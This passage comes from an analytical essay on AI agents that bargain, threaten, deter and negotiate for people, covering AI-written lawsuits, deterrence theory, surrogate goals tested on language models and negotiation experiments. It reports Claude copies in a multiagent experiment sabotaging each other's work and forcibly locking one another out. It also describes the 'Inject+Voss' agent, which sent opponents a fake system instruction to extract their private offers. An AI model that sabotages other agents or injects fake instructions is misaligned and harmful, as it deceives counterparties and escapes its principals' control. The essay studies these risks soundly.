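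The exact shares are uncertain. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so the Stanford researchers calibrated theirs on filings with invented citations, which AI had almost certainly written. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, many of whom sue without a lawyer.

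It is harder to say whether the AI-written claims are worse. Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints with a typical AI style, such as even sentence lengths and frequent use of certain words. These had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 in other self-represented plaintiffs' complaints, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The two groups' win rates were too low and too similar to tell apart. The comparison covers only finished cases, and people who turn to AI may have had weaker cases to begin with. Shah and Levy saw no clear sign of lower quality, according to AI Directory's *AI tools driving more self-represented court cases*.

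Habitual litigants also don't explain the AI-style complaints. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the AI-style complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints. If the win rate holds steady as the number of cases rises, more people will also win money they are owed.

Judges disagree about how AI filings affect their work. Judge Braswell, quoted in the article on Shah and Levy's study, finds AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, as do many of her colleagues. In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Lawyers contribute to the problem too. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes three Florida appeal judges rebuking a family lawyer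 for "frivolous, scattershot arguments" written with AI.

Companies must pay to answer such claims. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that firms that collect mortgage payments face a wave of suits filed without a lawyer, containing invented citations and long-debunked arguments. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* advises companies to assess each suit early, both to control costs and to respond fairly.

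Courts can already punish abuse, but they rarely fine people who sue for themselves. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) cites a worldwide tally of more than 1,200 cases in which courts sanctioned people over AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States. One lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700. TechRound counts at least 24 people suing for themselves who have paid a fine for their use of AI since mid-2023, including a plaintiff fined $1,500 for invented case law. Courts can easily spot an invented case, but they may not penalize a weak claim with accurate citations. Local rules are also patchy. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* found that only one trial court district in North Carolina had issued an order on AI.

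Making the loser pay both sides' costs has a larger effect, turning the 10% claim in the table from a small gain into a large loss. But it also removes nearly all the value of the 40% claim, and that tenant may be an honest person with a blurred photograph. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, argue that neither this rule nor the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs, leads people to sue when they should. They consider rules that also depend on how clearly a side has won, so that a court could charge someone whose case was hopeless and spare someone who narrowly lost. Many small claims courts don't shift lawyers' fees.

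These remedies also come too late, because they apply only once somebody files a lawsuit. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 companies baseless demands for $90 each, and fighting a lawsuit would cost each company $600. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, observed that a plaintiff who would never go to trial might still sue in the hope of a settlement. This can work if the defendant can't tell whether the plaintiff would go to trial, and AI makes that harder to tell by making every letter look equally professional. If half the companies pay, the sender collects $45,000 and no judge ever sees the demands. The court studies can't show how often this happens, because they count lawsuits, not letters.

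The agent's provider could prevent many unfounded demands by having the agent ask for a receipt or lease first, attach it to the letter, and threaten to sue only after the user has agreed to file. These checks would take the user a few minutes, but they would stop someone from sending 1,000 demands without 1,000 real purchases. Companies could help by promptly paying claims that come with evidence and refusing the rest.

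Refusing to let the agent bind itself would also stop some of the worst threats. A claim with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10, so nobody would pay even $50 to pursue it, and a company that recognises this can ignore the letter. If the agent were visibly committed to suing, the company would do better to settle for anything up to $610. The tenant doesn't need to bind her agent when suing costs $50, because her threat is already credible. But suppose she has a 90% chance of winning and her landlord has moved abroad, so that suing him would cost $1,500. He can safely ignore her good claim unless she can commit to a lawsuit that would lose her $600 on average.

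## Deterring attacks and extortion

A tenant whose lawsuit costs more than her deposit may still get the deposit back. Retaliating after an attack often gains nothing, because the damage is already done and the response only adds to the losses. An attacker who can see this won't expect a response. Threats to retaliate therefore depend more on commitment than threats to walk away, enforce a penalty clause or sue.

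Suppose two florists sell through the same online marketplace. Just before Mother's Day, the first could place fake orders that tie up the second's stock, which would bring him $100 in extra sales and cost her $200. She could report him to the marketplace, which would suspend him for a weekend and cost him $300. But gathering the evidence would take time worth $50 to her, and the marketplace wouldn't compensate her. Once he has attacked, she is better off not reporting him, unless she expects him to do it again.

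### When a threat deters

A threat deters a rational attacker if he believes that

chance of a response × its cost to him > chance that the attack works × his gain

*Deterrence theory* gives this as the usual condition. If the fake orders are certain to work, the rival weighs a sure gain of $100 against a possible loss of $300, so he will leave her alone if he thinks the chance of a response is more than one in three.

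The florist could make a response that likely by giving her AI agent a standing instruction to report every attack and locking that instruction with one of the devices described earlier. The agent would still have to find out who placed the orders, so a response isn't certain. The locked instruction is enough if the agent can trace 40% of the orders, but if it can trace only 25%, even a locked instruction won't deter him unless a report would cost him more than $400.

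An agent that is bad at identifying culprits can compensate by raising the punishment, but it will sometimes punish the wrong person.

### What false alarms cost

Without a commitment, the florist faces a 20% chance each year of an attack that costs her $200. Suppose the commitment cuts that chance to 2%, and each remaining attack costs her $250, including the $50 response. Her expected losses are

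without deterrence: 20% × $200 = $40 a year

with deterrence: 2% × $250 = $5 a year

The commitment saves her $35 a year if her agent never makes a mistake. Suppose the agent sometimes reports an innocent shop that merely cancelled a large order, and each mistake costs her $200 in compensation and lost goodwill. The commitment then saves her money only if she expects fewer than 35/200 = 0.175 mistakes a year, or about one every six years. If the commitment only halved the chance of an attack, to 10%, the limit would be 0.075 mistakes a year.

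An agent that watches a busy shop may find this standard hard to meet. If it examines 500 unusual orders a year, it can wrongly punish at most one in about 2,900.

The limit also leaves out the harm to innocent shops. At 0.175 mistakes and 0.02 real attacks a year, about nine out of ten reports would be against shops that had done nothing. If a wrongful suspension costs the other shop $300 and the florist weighs that loss equally with her own, each mistake costs a total of $500 and the limit falls to 0.07 a year. She should use the lower figure, because a legitimate threat has to spare third parties.

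False alarms also weaken the threat, because the rival cares about how much an attack *raises* his chance of punishment. If he has a 20% chance of a suspension even when he doesn't attack, the chance after an attack has to exceed 53% to deter him.

### How a mistake turns into a feud

So far, each mistake has ended with an apology and some compensation. But the innocent shop may have its own agent with instructions to respond to every attack, and that agent would treat a false report as an attack. If each response provokes another 80% of the time, one mistake leads to five responses on average. If the whole exchange cost the florist $1,000, she could afford only one mistake every 29 years.

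Agents can start such a feud without being told to retaliate. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared piece of software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging one another's work with increasing aggression while protecting their own.

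The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. Truces became possible when agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions. The agents often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

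But more capable models weren't always gentler. Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. The agents had far more power over a shared system than a shop's agent should have, so we can't infer from the experiment how often commercial agents would feud. But it is good evidence that an agent can mistake a clash of instructions for hostility, the kind of error that makes a binding threat to retaliate dangerous.

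Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a project at once, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If thousands of shops used the same agent, a payment failure that one copy mistook for an attack might look like an attack to every copy on the same afternoon. An average of 0.175 mistakes a year could then mean a long quiet period followed by thousands of reports at once.

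The simplest precaution is for the florist's agent to message the other shop before reporting a cancelled order and wait a day for an explanation. This barely weakens the threat, since it delays a guilty rival's suspension by only a day. The florist could also limit the agent to one response per incident, so that it refers any counter-attack to her.

### Lawful responses and hacking back

The legitimacy of a deterrent threat usually depends on whether the person making it may carry out the threatened response, since anyone may demand not to be attacked. The main responses differ in how much commitment they need and in what happens if the agent picks the wrong target.

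| Response | Reason to follow through after an attack | Effect on an innocent target |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Prevents further losses | Locks out a customer until someone restores access |
| Ending dealings | Avoids a partner who may attack again | Loses a good partner, and hurts both sides |
| Reporting | Little direct gain, unless it stops a repeat | Forces the target to answer a false accusation |
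| Suing | May recover the loss | Makes the target pay for a defence |
| Hacking back | Possible recovery of data, or revenge | Damages a stranger's computers |

Blocking needs the least commitment because it is in the victim's interest anyway. Unlike punishment, it deters by making attacks less likely to work, so a principal who improves her defences can rely on a much weaker threat. For example, if the florist's agent checks new accounts and stops 70% of fake orders, her rival's expected gain falls from $100 to $30. A 10% chance of a $300 suspension is then enough to deter him, instead of a one-in-three chance.

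Ending dealings with an attacker deters him only if he wants to keep dealing with the principal, and it may hurt the principal as much as him. Reporting or suing him is slower, but a third party then decides whether to punish him. A marketplace, for example, can look at the evidence and refuse to suspend an innocent shop. That makes reporting and suing safer to automate, although a careless agent can still flood the marketplace with unfounded reports.

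Hacking back means breaking into the attacker's computers to delete stolen data, disable the machines or cause other damage. It is generally illegal for private people and companies, even when the other side attacked first. It can also easily hit the wrong target, because attackers often work through hijacked computers. If an agent traced fake orders to a dental practice's hijacked server and wiped it, the agent would harm the practice, which is another victim of the same attacker, and its patients.

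A threat to hack back therefore fails the first test of legitimacy, because the principal is not allowed to carry it out. Locking the instruction would be worse, because nobody could stop the agent when the dentist called.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

That test assumes that a threat is wrong if the threatened act is wrong. The philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned this assumption in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), which imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The country has to mean the threat, because spies would probably discover a bluff. But it also knows that retaliating would be wrong if the attack came anyway, since that would kill millions of innocent people.

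Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation, which has four features:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
- The intention would very likely prevent it.
- Both harms are very large, and the threatened one is about as large as the attack or smaller.
- The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack happened.

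He then adds the moral premise that one should do whatever has the best expected results when a great deal of harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate will probably prevent a catastrophe without hurting anyone, so it is right, even though retaliating would be wrong. It can therefore be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

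This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle seems obvious because intentions normally matter through the acts they lead to. Someone who plans a murder is no better if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can act. But a deterrent intention has effects of its own, and if it succeeds, the defender never carries out the intended act. The defender may also have no desire to retaliate.

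Another difficulty is that a good and rational person can't form this intention, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it might be right for her to corrupt herself by deliberately becoming vengeful enough to retaliate. He mentions that she could avoid this by handing control to people who are eager to punish the attacker, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

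Philosophers have disagreed about which part of the argument to give up. Anthony Kenny held that it is wrong even to form the intention to retaliate. In a 1984 paper, David Gauthier defended carrying out the threat, but on grounds of rationality rather than morality. He argued that if the best policy is to threaten retaliation sincerely, a rational defender adopts it, and she can't consistently accept the policy while rejecting the acts it requires.

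*Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) makes a parallel argument that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. This is plausible for mild punishments. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 2022) suggests that a parent may be entitled to take something away from a child after a fair warning, even if doing so without the warning would have been wrong. It is much harder to believe that a warning could justify killing millions of bystanders, who may never have heard it and could not have prevented the attack.

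Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replies to Gauthier that forming an intention and acting on it are different acts at different times, so one can be right and the other wrong. He thinks one can consistently approve of a policy and condemn what it would require if it failed. He finds it sad that doing the right thing today might cause a wrong act tomorrow.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew part of his defence. In his new example, two neighbours maintain a lane together. One threatens to stop work if the other does, although he would rather maintain the lane alone than let it decay. If the threat fails, he has learned that making it was a mistake, and carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier now thought that a rational person would not carry out such a threat, and so could not sincerely make it.

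Gauthier made an exception for a policy of making threats. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one price cut and still be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliating. On this view, it is rational for the florist to file her $50 report, because the policy saves her about $35 a year before counting false alarms. But she could not rationally threaten to close her own shop in protest, since closing it would cost more than the policy could save. Gauthier calls a threat of this kind "apocalyptic", and he excludes it even if it would almost certainly work.

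A principal who locks an AI agent into retaliating makes only one decision, before any attack, so nobody has to be vengeful enough to choose retaliation afterward. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without forming the troubling intention to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour likewise consider Gauthier's original calculation sensible only when a prior commitment guarantees the response. But automatic retaliation is no less harmful, and the principal still has to justify switching on an agent that they know might do something terrible.

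Kavka's argument doesn't justify threatening wrongful harm in an ordinary dispute, because its premise applies only when an enormous amount of harm is at stake. He expected real cases to be rare, since bluffing usually works. Lewis went further and called the paradox bogus as a description of actual nuclear deterrence. A florist with only $200 at stake can instead threaten responses that would also be right to carry out.

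### Punishing extortion or never giving in

An extortionist uses a threat to get something he has no right to. Suppose a man tells the florist's agent that he will spend $100 on fake one-star reviews unless she pays him $200. The reviews would cost her $500 in lost sales. He has set up a program to post them automatically, so he can't back down. His threat is profitable on average if

chance that she pays × $200 > chance that she refuses × $100

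He gains if she is more than one-third likely to pay. She can try to make the threat unprofitable in two ways.

One option is to punish the threat itself. If she reports every extortionist, whether or not she pays, and each report has a 50% chance of costing him $300, he expects to lose another $150. He then gains only if she is more than 83% likely to pay. Reporting therefore protects even a victim who usually pays. But it costs her $50 each time and does nothing against someone the authorities can't find. The agent could also falsely accuse someone, such as an angry customer whose demand for a refund it mistakes for extortion.

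The other way is never to give in. If the extortionist knows that the flower seller will refuse, he expects to lose $100 and has no reason to threaten her. Gauthier suggests that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, because a policy of resistance may be the rational response. A flower seller who never pays also needs no evidence about who is threatening her, and can't punish the wrong person.

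Like any commitment, this policy has to be visible. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) discusses a case borrowed from Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats can no longer influence the man, so he has no reason to carry them out. A florist could get a similar advantage by giving her agent no authority to pay ransoms and making sure extortionists know it.

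Parfit also shows how never giving in can go wrong. Two people live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The victim's only way to stay free is to make himself into someone who ignores all threats. The bomber can see that he has done this, so the threats should stop. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut, and the victim is now disposed to ignore that threat too.

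On Gauthier's early view, the victim is rational to refuse because he had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Gauthier later added that the victim must still have reason to believe that this change made his life go better. Parfit responds with a harder version of the case. The victim's stubbornness once saved his life, so it has done him more good than harm, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Even under Gauthier's revised rule, he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die. This example makes it very hard to deny Parfit's conclusion that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

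Real extortionists may be as careless as the bomber. They may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may have sent the same automatic threat to thousands of people. If the florist always paid and received two threats a year, she would lose $400 a year. If she always refuses, each threat carried out costs her $500, so refusing saves money only if she expects fewer than 0.8 threats a year to be carried out. When the threat is against someone's life, no plausible saving would justify a policy that nobody could suspend.

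Her agent also has to recognise extortion. A landlord's agent with orders never to give in to threats would ignore a tenant who has a receipt for her deposit and legitimately threatens to sue for it. The landlord would then have to pay both the deposit and the court costs. A sensible policy is to resist only illegitimate threats, so the agent has to judge both the demand and the threatened act. An extortionist can exploit this by disguising his demand as an unpaid invoice.

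### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something she cares about. This reduces the harm from threats without making the victim any more stubborn. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann first described it publicly in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compared the extra goal to a honeypot.

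For example, the florist could make her agent care as much about the extortionist burning $100 of his own money as about his spending $100 on fake reviews. He can then threaten to burn the money. If she would have paid half the time before, she still pays half the time, and he makes the same average profit:

50% × $200 − 50% × $100 = $50

Her expected loss from each threat falls from $350 to $100. She still pays $200 half the time, but when she refuses, he burns his money and her shop's reputation is unharmed. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement.

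The extortionist has to believe that the agent will treat both threats alike. Even then, he has no reason to choose the harmless one. The florist could give him a reason by making her agent slightly less willing to pay when he threatens her reviews. But if he overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened her reviews, her agent would be less willing to pay to prevent a threat that can hurt her from being carried out.

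In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as another obstacle, because each side may not know how attractive the other finds each kind of threat. A rival florist might prefer the fake reviews because they would also bring him her customers. Someone else might pretend to burn $100 while sending it to his own second account.

A surrogate goal, unlike a policy of refusal, leaves extortion as profitable as before. It is most useful against threats that refusal would not deter, especially if carrying them out would do great harm. A principal who expects refusal to stop most threats may be better off refusing.

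### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an entry in an online directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost.

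The model had to either give in or refuse. The researchers normally sampled 20 answers to each threat, so they could compare how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. A perfect method would make these rates equal.

The researchers had to adjust the models' normal behaviour before testing. Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made any surrogate goal trivial to adopt. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers told them not to give in to pointless ones.

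They compared four methods:

1. **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning** trained a model on examples of the desired responses. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
3. **Three separate steps** had a model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
4. **Three steps with a trained translator** worked in the same way, but used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

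Separating the steps keeps the surrogate goal out of the input to the model that makes the decision. If the input included the fact that the company would only burn its own money, the model might refuse more often, since nobody would get hurt. In the last step, the input contains only a threat to spread rumours, and the model responds as it normally would.

The researchers also looked for side effects. They tested threats that should not matter to anyone, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. They wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. For example, an agent should not campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. They used standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness to measure whether the surrogate goal interfered with other work.

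| Method | Match with normal responses to threats | Change when money might burn without a threat | Effect on standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Poor | Just over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without | Lower scores for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% | Little or none |
| Three steps, with or without a trained translator | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model | Little or none |

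Fine-tuning and the three-step methods also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, and neither made models generally more likely to give in to pointless ones. The single prompt did badly on ordinary threats and inconsistently on pointless ones. It sharply reduced Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores held up.

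Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step approach because it had the fewest side effects. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model handles the request exactly as it would have without the extra goal. Fine-tuning worked better when a model learned from its own responses than from those of the more powerful GPT-4.

The researchers tested old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a single prompt much better, which would weaken the case for the more elaborate methods.

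The scenarios were also simpler than real extortion. Each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the agent could only give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner might respond to a threat of rumours by advertising, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat of burning money would be. Most importantly, no extortionist took part. The experiment tested whether the victim's agent would respond the same way to both threats, but the owner is safer only if the company decides to burn its money instead of spreading rumours.

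## What experiments show about tough and cooperative AI negotiators

Researchers have run several large experiments in which AI agents haggled in different styles. Hard bargaining helped in some and backfired in others. These results are limited evidence about whether binding threats help a principal, because the researchers mostly varied how agents talked and how much they asked for, rather than whether agents were bound to carry out their threats.

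### Two markets among Anthropic's staff

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for Project Deal, a San Francisco market in which their agents later struck 186 deals. In each interview, which took less than ten minutes, Claude asked what the employee wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent got a prompt based on the answers and $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

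Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, but the researchers could study all 782 deals.

Some employees asked for a tough negotiator, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Claude read the interviews and sorted the aggressive instructions from the rest. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the gap was about $1, too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an average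 of $0.56 more, which was also consistent with chance.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A user whose agent lacked some useful bargaining power might not notice either.

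The result for aggressive instructions is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may have been selling different kinds of things from other sellers. Adjusting for the asking price may also hide part of the effect, since setting a high asking price is one way to bargain hard. The estimates are also imprecise, and those for aggressive buyers are compatible with anything from saving about $3.30 to paying about $4.50 more. The experiment could therefore have missed a saving from aggressive prompts as large as the saving from a better model.

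The setting was also friendly. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet to hand over their goods, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive.

In Project Swap, published in September 2026, Anthropic had more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could score the results. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

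Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which removed the problem of aggressive people choosing aggressive prompts. The model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about what their users wanted, and a tougher agent would have had the same problem.

### A competition that rewarded warmth

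*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, a competition in which 253 participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents and every agent negotiated with every other. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 in the published version.

The final round had three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant, and a recruiter with a job candidate. Both of these covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, if the tenant cares most about moving in early and the landlord cares most about keeping the flat occupied, the tenant can accept a longer lease in exchange for an earlier move-in date.

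All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers told them they could walk away. Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). One researcher checked a sample of the scores.

The two traits had different effects:

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
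| Reaching a deal | More often | No significant difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Own points overall, with several issues | More | No significant difference |
| Impression left on the other agent | Better | No significant difference |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents did well mainly because they avoided deadlock and so made more deals, though on slightly worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms but left less for the two sides to share.

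The prompt for an agent called "The Art of the Deal" told it to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much even for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did better by combining toughness with warmth. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal.

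Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", cheated. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and promising that the agent wouldn't see the answers. It claimed more value than any other agent in the preprint, but ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. Its success is little evidence about toughness, because its advantage came from stealing the other side's private information.

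The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81% of the time, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. Preparation apparently helped its principal more than ruthlessness would have.

The competition did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones. Every negotiation was a single encounter, so the agents had no history to draw on. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that also walked away often in the commercial scenarios that Zhang and colleagues tested. Part of the penalty for ruthlessness may therefore come from that model's tendency to walk away. A current model might stay and accept whatever gain was on offer.

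### Aggressive offers in a trading game

Hard bargaining looks better in an experiment from Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. The other colours had a different value for each player, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00, and players knew only their own values.

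The three players took turns proposing trades until each had made three proposals. After each proposal, the other two players decided at the same time whether to accept. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random.

The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them whatever their chips gained in value, on top of a fixed fee. They then repeated the games with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with specially written Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible set of values the other players might place on their chips. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, then rules out any possibility that doesn't fit the others' responses.

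The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals, which the others often rejected. Even so, their groups achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, groups of language models could reach 62% and groups of people 59%. The language models made cautious proposals that conceded a lot, and other language models usually accepted them. People's offers were closer to an even split, but the others rejected them more often.

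These results do not show that aggressive agents beat soft ones, because Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups. Bayesian agents traded only with other Bayesian agents. The percentages are also group totals, and taking a larger share from another player does not by itself increase the total.

Suppose a player values blue chips at $0.20 each, and the other two players value them at $0.90 and $0.40. She offers five blue chips for three green ones. Both of the others would gain, so both accept, and the game picks one at random. The group gains $3.50 if the chips go to the player who values them at $0.90, but only $1 if they go to the other player.

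If she asks for eight green chips instead, only the player with the $0.90 value accepts. The group is then sure to gain $3.50, and her own gain rises from $0.50 to $3. The larger request works like an auction because it sends the chips to whoever values them most. This effect may explain part of the Bayesian agents' success, as may their skill at learning from rejections, and neither advantage depends on threatening anyone.

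Rejection also did little harm in this game, because a player whose first proposal failed could try again on her next turn with a better idea of what the others wanted. "The Art of the Deal" had no second chance once its opponent left.

### Why the results differ

The cost of a failed deal goes a long way towards explaining these results. Suppose a warm agent sells the $60 bicycle 90% of the time and gains $18 when it does. A harsh agent sells it only 60% of the time, but gains $24. The seller's average gain from either agent is

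chance of a sale × gain from the sale + chance of failure × value of the fallback

The fallback is whatever the seller gains if this buyer leaves, such as the profit from selling to someone else.

| Gain from the fallback | Warm agent | Harsh agent |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16.20 | $14.40 |
| $6 | $16.80 | $16.80 |
| $15 | $17.70 | $20.40 |

The warm agent earns more when there is no other buyer, but the harsh agent earns more if a second buyer is ready to pay $75, because losing the first buyer then costs the seller much less. The same style can therefore do better in one experiment and worse in another, even if the other agents respond to it in the same way.

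Repeated dealing can reverse the result again. Suppose a shop with the same figures has a customer who keeps coming back until a negotiation fails. On average, the warm agent makes nine sales to her for a total gain of $162, while the harsh agent makes one and a half for a total of $36. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth might matter more when agents remember earlier meetings, but they couldn't test this in their competition.

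However, memory can also help a firm negotiator by giving it a reputation for never cutting its prices, a benefit that a bad temper does not bring.

How well an assertive agent does also depends heavily on what the parties are negotiating about. If they are only settling the price of a chair, the agent can only move that price. When there are several issues, the agents have to discover which concessions one side can easily make and the other values, and an agent that concentrates on its own demands may miss them.

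How well toughness works also depends on the opponent. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale University has highlighted an analysis of bargaining among five leading models. Its notice of 5 December omits the models' names and the winner, but it probably describes the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, since the figures match and Dirk Bergemann is a Yale economist. In that experiment, some models accepted losing deals more often against one tough opponent than they did on average. Toughness can therefore succeed by exploiting an agent's mistakes, and this advantage should shrink as agents improve.

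### A harsh manner is not a commitment

An agent's tone doesn't show whether it is bound to its stated price. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent writes that $85 is its final offer and that the buyer should stop wasting its time, but sells when she offers $70. Another agent apologises, says it would love her to have the bicycle, and sends her the platform's confirmation that it can't sell for less than $85 before Monday. If she offers $70, it thanks her and refuses.

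Only the polite agent has made a binding threat. That depends on what the agent will do after the buyer says no, and on whether she can tell beforehand. The agent's tone doesn't determine either of these, and neither does a high opening price, because an agent that asks for $95 may be willing to come down to $65.

MIT Sloan compares the competition to the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or to take advantage of each other. Friendly programs did best in those tournaments too. The most famous of them, Tit for Tat, cooperated on its first move and then copied the other program's previous move, which meant it retaliated whenever the other program took advantage of it. It succeeded by combining friendliness with predictable retaliation, so its success gives little reason to reject threats.

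In the competition, an agent's ruthlessness came from a prompt that its opponents couldn't see, so Katz's argument about secret contracts applies. The opponents saw only the harsh words that the prompt produced. Those words gave them plenty of reason to dislike dealing with the agent, but no proof that it would refuse a reasonable offer.

Sellers' agents in Project Deal also had no way to prove to a buyer that a price was final, although sellers could tell Claude the lowest price they would accept. In the chip game, a player who proposed a greedy trade could propose a generous one on the next turn.

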